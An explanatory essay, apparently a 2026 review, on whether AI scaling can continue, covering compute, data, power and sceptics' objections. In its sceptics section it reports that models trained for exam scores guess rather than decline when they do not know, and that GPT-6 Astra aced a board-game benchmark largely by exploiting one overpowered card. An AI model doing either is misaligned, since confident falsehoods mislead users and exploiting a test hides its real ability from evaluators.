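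Another reader objected that Ord had compared RL and inference as if they were substitutes. The reader argued that GPT-4 does not reach GPT-5's level however long it works on a problem, so RL raises the limit of what extra inference can achieve. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that the developer then pays for both. A typical subscriber pays less than a dollar a day. If the next big step needs 1,000 times the inference, the same use would cost hundreds of dollars a day, and Ord doubts that most people would pay more than about ten. The reader thought customers would pay far more for a model that can finish longer and more valuable tasks.

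Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objected that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast.

Ord had assumed that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 30 times the inference takes about three years to return to the old price. If the cost fell tenfold a year instead, it would take about 18 months, and a 1,000-fold increase would take three years to offset. Higher inference costs therefore mean a delay for customers who can wait, but they remain a burden for developers who must always offer the newest ability, because the price of an ability falls only after some model has reached it.

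### Measuring better methods

The falling price of a given ability combines cheaper chips, cheaper ways of running models and better training. To isolate training, researchers ask how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues did this with their common scale. They wrote ability as

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and three generations of Meta's LLaMA models met that condition. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

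With compute held constant, that rise in b would add about 0.3 units of ability a year. The best models gained an average of 0.55 units a year over the whole period. On this measure, better methods account for slightly more than half of the gain and extra compute for the rest. But the split depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA generations imply that methods improve four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. Once statistical error is included, the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

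"Better methods" also covers better data. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho attributes much of the progress to filtered text, text written by other models and practice tasks for RL. One such technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the gains that seem to come from better methods come from earlier scaling.

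### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Anson Ho and others had estimated in 2024 that progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

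They began by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. The total stayed below 100 even with published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data.

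They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The loss falls faster with compute for transformers, so their advantage grows. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for an old method and as C^(−b) for a new one, where C is now compute and b is larger than a. The old method then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one, and the saving grows as

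C^(b/a − 1)

It keeps growing as long as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

The curves, extended to 2023 levels of compute, give a total reduction in compute of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

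The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. But they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so against that baseline the rate of improvement is zero.

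The 352 is a rough figure. The experiments were small, with LSTM runs of fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the extrapolation reaches about 10²². Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fit equally well gave very different answers when extrapolated over that kind of distance. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho adds that abilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. The finding that a transformer's advantage grows with scale is firmer, because it appears within the experiments.

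If the finding holds for other methods, cutting compute would also slow the search for better ones. The transformer looked like a modest improvement in a small trial, so a laboratory without the compute for larger trials could have passed it over. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. This complicates the case for diversified investment, since a small trial of a rival approach may not show how well it would work at scale.

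Part of the measured progress also depends on compute continuing to grow. The earlier calculation showed pretraining's reducible loss still falling by 19% a year under flat spending, but it assumed that better algorithms make compute go 2.8 times as far each year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6 times when model size and data stay fixed. With that figure, the loss would fall by about 12% a year.

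This may exaggerate the danger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute became scarce, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

### Whether AI can speed up its own research

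Defenders of scaling have another answer to diminishing returns. If AI systems take over AI research, better methods could arrive faster and make up for the rising cost of each improvement. People call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating without any more people or compute. Their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale, when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The unknown is u, the increase in research productivity per point. The loop can sustain itself only if u exceeds about 15%.

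Cunningham and colleagues estimate that u has been about 9%. Anthropic staff said that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and the best public models had gained 16 points since early 2025. Their actual productivity gain is probably lower than the staff reported, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the gap is much wider, and that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the disagreement could come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gives 2–4% per point, and the loop would need to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

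The threshold is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the estimate of 9% would be enough. If methods improve 2.1-fold a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the threshold rises to 23%. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that their calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

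A loop too weak to sustain itself can still offset diminishing returns. If it has 56% of the required strength, as Cunningham's 9% estimate implies, each improvement in methods leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. A given growth in people and compute would therefore improve methods about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, or 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast on Naam's figures.

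These calculations assume that AI stays equally useful as it takes on more of the research, and there is evidence against that. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while people's returns on further spending held up better. Gundlach and colleagues' finding is a second obstacle, since the agents' best ideas may need large training runs before they show a benefit. Time is a third obstacle, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that truly explosive growth requires the time per cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero, and frontier training runs still take weeks or months.

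Other evidence suggests the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

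OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses its models, and its research may have sped up far less.

Progress could have stayed steady despite such heavy use of AI because AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of research, or because AI helped very little and the gains came from extra compute. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much of a developer's progress came from its models, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish.

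## Whether data, chips and power will run short

Even if extra compute keeps improving models, developers need enough data, chips and electricity to keep scaling. The compute used to train frontier LLMs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and supplies of all three inputs have grown more slowly. A shortage could stop larger training runs or only make them more expensive.

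### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, updated a 2022 analysis and estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough to train on. The estimate already allows for using the same text several times. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that the stock of web text grows only 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice and grow models and data at the same rate, they will use twice as much text each year. The largest known datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. If they doubled every year from mid-2024, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in early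 2027, 300 trillion in late 2028 and 1,000 trillion in mid-2030.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast a similar but wider window, from 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues advised, as many now do, and later if they put new compute into RL instead of pretraining.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes from such figures that data is "the true limiting factor" and that compute is effectively unbounded, because developers can always add chips or train for longer. The shortage is worst for good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English. But chips and training time are limited too, and developers can use compute in several ways to make up for missing text.

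### Using the same text again

The simplest is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sums up what Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023: up to about four passes over a dataset cost almost nothing in quality, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. In the law they fitted, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the value of repeated text decays exponentially:

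effective data = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* controls how fast repetition loses value. With R\* at 15, which roughly matches the 2023 results, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original data and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. However many passes are made, they are never worth more than 16 times the original data.

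Kim and colleagues found that the usual training recipe does worse than this formula predicts. They gave small models only 200 million tokens and as much compute as they could use. After too many passes through the data, the models learned the peculiarities of their training text (overfitting), and their loss on new text began to rise. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. They lowered the loss further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined result. A single model trained on the outputs of eight others kept 83% of the benefit from averaging, so users need not run all eight.

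If frontier developers could cut their need for text by the same proportion, the shortage would come more than two years later, because that need doubles each year. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the saving persists with more data, but the largest datasets of 2024 contained 75,000 times as much text as their main experiments used.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of data to the calculation. As data become more expensive, the cheapest plan uses a smaller dataset and more passes over it. A shortage of text therefore raises spending on compute well before it stops a training run.

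Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives about 400 trillion tokens. But its plausible range was 2 to 290 tokens per image or second, and nobody knows how much video would improve a model's reasoning.

### Text written by models

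Developers can also train on synthetic data, which models produce. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model can write many solutions to a coding problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass the tests.

Epoch AI roughly estimated how much compute a developer would need to generate synthetic data for a model trained with ten times the compute of its current one. Having the current model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer, but improves the answer about as much as ten times the training compute would. Generating the new model's whole dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute would double. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the doubling would mean a delay of about five months. In 2024 Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, because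 it had not yet seen the technique succeed in pretraining at frontier scale.

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models get worse by training on one another's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly poor text.

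For example, suppose each generation estimates a bell curve from 100 samples of the previous generation's estimate. A small sample tends to understate the spread, so the estimated variance shrinks by 1% on average each time. After 100 generations, 37% of it is left.

The collapse depends on each generation's data replacing the data before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models do not collapse if developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it. In their simplest case, a linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if they accumulate.

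Checking answers also helps, because a test that rejects wrong ones adds information the model did not have. Collapse is therefore a small risk in mathematics and programming, where answers can be tested, but a greater one in work that only another model can judge. Epoch AI warned that imperfect checking could make the quality of synthetic data level off.

RL avoids the shortage of text in another way, by having the model produce its own training data as it attempts tasks. The model works in an RL environment, which consists of a setting where it can act, such as a software project or a simulated website, and a way of scoring the result. Developers may still run short of suitable tasks, which must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and many kinds of work are difficult to score automatically.

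Synthetic data and reinforcement learning replace text with compute. For its Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network. If text runs out, progress will depend even more on chips and electricity.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow, measured in arithmetic operations:

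| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The delays arise because a network's layers process data one after another, so each batch takes a minimum time however many chips a developer has. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected electricity to become the limit first and chips second. Epoch AI's 2025 report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, again found that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer, commissioned the report.

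### Four more years of growth

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its power needs can be estimated from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations over 72 days on chips that needed 27 megawatts (MW). With the same efficiency and training time, Grok 4 would have needed 12.5 times as much power, or about 340 MW. This is close to the 300 MW that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reported for xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025.

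If the largest training run grew fivefold each year, after four years it would use 5⁴, or 625, times as much computation. Its power demand would grow less, because chips do about 1.28 times as much computation per watt each year as they did the year before. Developers can also halve the power by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and reduce it further by spreading the work over nine months instead of 72 days. The table gives the resulting power demand in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 MW.

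| Largest run in mid-2029 | Fourfold yearly growth | Fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Increase over Grok 4 | 256 times | 625 times |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Power with better chips only | 32 GW | 79 GW |
| Also with 8-bit numbers | 16 GW | 39 GW |
| Also with a nine-month run | 4.3 GW | 10 GW |

The United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023, so 79 GW would be a sixth of that and 10 GW about 2%. Epoch AI thought that a single site could have 2 to 5 GW by 2030, and that the best-supplied developer could probably gather about 8 GW by linking several sites. Fourfold growth therefore fits within Epoch AI's forecast, but fivefold growth slightly exceeds its central estimate.

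Developers can make the last two savings only once. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, increasing compute fivefold each year would require 3.9 times as much power each year.

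### How supply has grown since

Chip production is ahead of what the run in the 2024 study requires. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs almost 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. If one developer can get at most a fifth of the supply, the total supply must be about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in 2027.

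Epoch AI finds that new capacity is growing at that rate, down from about sixfold in 2023. In 2024 the tightest bottlenecks in production were making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with processors. Output can still jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

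The leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled that year. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's supply tripled, they would need all of it by mid-2031, or by mid-2029 if supply grew only 2.5-fold a year. They would have to slow down before then unless the industry more than doubled its spending each year from about $1 trillion in 2027, which depends on whether investors will keep funding it. If investors don't, Epoch AI expects slower growth but no "wall", since new chips would keep adding to the stock even if spending were flat.

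Growth also pauses while new sites are built. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. Two larger sites should then bring the record back to its trend. A shortage of chips had already held back pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called this "a pause, not a halt" and reported that developers had too few chips for much larger runs and had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

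Power capacity has also grown faster than Epoch AI assumed when it projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 GW in two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centres to come online in 2027 alone, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported in October 2026.

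The grid is slower to expand. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants have waited an average of five years for a connection. Developers can avoid some of the delay by building gas plants, which take less than two years. Epoch AI estimated that if developers paid for their own gas power, it would add about 20% to the cost of H100 chips and about 40% to the cost of chips in 2030. At those prices, electricity makes scaling more expensive but does not prevent it, at least up to about 100 GW. Expansion beyond that would be unprecedented.

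### Local opposition

Communities can block a data centre even when the developer has the money and electricity for it. Local governments in the United States passed more than 300 bans or moratoriums between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter.

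These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, so they overstate the lost capacity. SemiAnalysis checked each project and found that most moratoriums didn't cover the relevant site, permit or period. Of about 21 GW planned in the affected areas, only about 2.3 GW was likely to be late. That is 6% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, though the count leaves out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator.

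Delays from all causes are more common. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due in 2025 were late, though few projects had been cancelled, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes news reports that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Opposition could still limit construction more tightly if states adopt their own bans.

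### Higher prices, and who pays them

The shortage users have noticed so far is in inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Prices rise when demand outgrows supply for long, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic's subscribers reached their usage limits sooner at busy times. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

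Higher prices would also affect the alternatives to LLMs, because models for video, robotics and biology run on the same kinds of chips. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding tool surged. Higher prices would be hardest on any approach that, like the transformer, shows its full advantage only at scale.

A shortage of human text would mainly affect LLMs, since systems that learn from video or from their own experience need much less of it. It would therefore strengthen the case for other approaches. A shortage of chips or power would favour only approaches that need much less compute.

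## Abilities that sceptics say scaling cannot supply

Even if developers have enough chips and electricity to keep scaling, larger models might still lack some ability that people have. Prominent sceptics differ on which one. Gary Marcus points to reliability, Yann LeCun to understanding cause and effect, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever to learning from experience, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, to solving unfamiliar problems. Others doubt that LLMs can produce new ideas. If any of them is right, models could keep improving at most tasks and still fall short of AGI.

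By December 2026, models had closed two of these gaps under strict rules by mastering unfamiliar puzzle games and solving famous open problems in mathematics. They had narrowed the gaps in reliability and in modelling cause and effect. Current tests do not settle whether models can keep learning after training, or how good their ideas are in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

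Marcus has long argued that an LLM produces likely text and keeps no separate record of facts to check it against, so the same process produces both true statements and fluent falsehoods. A larger model will get more facts right, but on this view it will still make things up ("hallucinate") where it lacks the facts.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics that a model may decline to answer. The firm's hallucination rate is

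wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions a model fails to get right, not the share of all its answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October 2026 the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

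Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it answers 24% of all questions wrongly and declines to answer 16%. With a rate of 4%, it answers fewer than 2% wrongly and declines to answer 38%.

All these systems are large LLMs, so their shared design cannot explain the difference between 4% and 59%. A model can also apparently be cautious without being weak. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed Gemini 4 Argon level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, just behind the leaders.

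Training is a more likely cause. On an ordinary exam, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and a refusal earns nothing, so a model trained for high exam scores learns to guess. AA-Omniscience also has a combined score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under that score, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing beats refusing only when p is above one half.

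A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate does not prove knowledge. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The combined score, which runs from −100 to 100, accounts for both knowledge and caution. When the test launched in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced questions that were too easy for models and corrected ambiguous ones, so newer scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

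Marcus is right that the problem has persisted through several generations of larger models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test and still guesses more often than it declines to answer. But the Gemini results fit poorly with the stronger claim that LLMs cannot avoid the problem. Guessing also matters less when a model can look facts up. After using Claude Fable 5.2, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it was "almost" AGI for computer work and that its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

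### Prediction without cause and effect

Before leaving Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." as quoted in Transformer. He argues that predicting the next word does not force a model to learn how the world responds to actions, and that much of this knowledge never appears in text. A system that acts has to know which changes its own actions would cause, and knowing what predicts an event is not enough for that. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain.

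Two studies of small transformers are often cited on opposite sides of this debate. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, which recovered the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to change a disc, the network's next moves fitted the altered board, which showed that it was using its internal board to choose moves.

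In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. Nearly every turn the models predicted was possible. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from those predictions contained physically impossible streets. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the models' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

The findings are compatible because the two teams tested for different things. Li's team looked for the current state of the game inside the network. Vafa's team applied a stricter standard, checking whether all of a network's predictions fitted a single map. The training data also differed. The more successful Othello network had trained on randomly generated games, which reach many odd positions on the 64-square board, whereas ordinary car journeys rarely include the detours that a closed street requires. A transformer can therefore form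 a usable model of a small world that its data cover well, but it can also predict almost perfectly from a model that fails once conditions change.

Neither study is strong evidence about frontier LLMs, which train on far more varied data and can act, observe the result and correct themselves. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games whose rules players must discover for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. When the testers let it run code during a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, another to simulate moving guards, and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. The third program suggests that the model was doing more than matching patterns, because it was testing its own understanding of the game.

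These games follow fixed rules, unlike most of the physical world. Artificial Analysis has begun testing how well language models plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. This early version of the test consists of basic tasks, and the firm is adding harder ones. LeCun's objection now applies mainly to harder physical situations than these, and to the question of whether LLMs are an efficient way to learn about them.

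### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what happens when it acts. Its weights are fixed after training, so it cannot learn from anything it does in use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it always needs updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because it comes from a simpler source than the world.

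Training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is the main technical obstacle to updating a model while people use it. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with a modified form of the standard training method. If he is right, LLM developers could adopt that method, and frozen weights would reflect how today's products are built more than a limit on what scaling can achieve.

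Sutskever is more concerned with how much experience a system needs. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road miles alone are about 130,000 times the teenager's. The comparison overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because it leaves out years of watching traffic and a brain shaped by evolution. Waymo's system is also not an LLM, so the example concerns neural networks in general.

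Sutskever's explanation is that the teenager has a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going, which gives feedback at every moment and not only at the end. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical commentary on the interview, objects that he names the missing part without explaining how to build it.

Patel defended LLMs as a starting point in a reply to Sutton, borrowing Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation could not have skipped. Patel also thinks models might learn continually through brief extra training during use. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that the whole system has to keep learning, but the LLM inside it does not have to. An agent with fixed weights can keep notes, write programs and consult them the next day. This works well for facts and rules, but it is less obvious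 that notes can replace skills that people acquire through practice and cannot put into words.

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models learn from practice. A model plays Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, eight times to learn and then twice for a score. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning. Epoch AI saw no improvement even across 30 games in a row, and the models stayed far below expert players.

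GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, largely by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Epoch AI now reports that average play is better than the median human's. That is a large gain in skill, but the objection is about improvement from one game to the next, and a model that plays well from the start could have learned nothing from practice. Epoch AI's tests on the video game Slay the Spire don't settle the question either. In six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, but that compares newer models with older ones.

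### Unfamiliar problems

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. By that definition, a high score on a familiar kind of test may show only that the developer trained the system on many similar questions. He has argued that LLMs mostly apply patterns stored in training, and that scaling adds more patterns but little ability to handle problems that fit none of them.

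The ARC-AGI tests use problems meant to be new to everyone and to require only basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, infer the goal, predict what each action will do, and plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many ordinary people need.

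| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (end of 2025) | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro inside a program by the company Poetiq (end of 2025) | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
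| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |

The early figures come from a statement, reproduced by Willison (2024), in which Chollet called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase". The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to this software. With reasoning switched off, the model still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the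 standard one.

OpenAI's harness is legitimate under a rule Chollet set out for an earlier model. He rejects software built for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Preserving a model's reasoning does not give it the rules of a game, and human players also remember their own reasoning. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. Together, the two scores suggest that the model can work out unfamiliar rules but is less good at deciding what to write down.

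ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, needing fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This also counts against Sutskever's claim that models need far more experience than people, at least within a single short game. People were still cheaper, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by human testers at ARC Prize's rate of about $12.78 per game attempted.

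It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the games were, because outsiders do not know how many similar games OpenAI used in training. This matters because Chollet's definition requires an allowance for prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report on the previous year's competition, concluded that AI reasoning still depended on the knowledge a model had absorbed, and warned that models could overfit to a type of puzzle without having seen the exact questions. ARC Prize calls the model's result a major milestone but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

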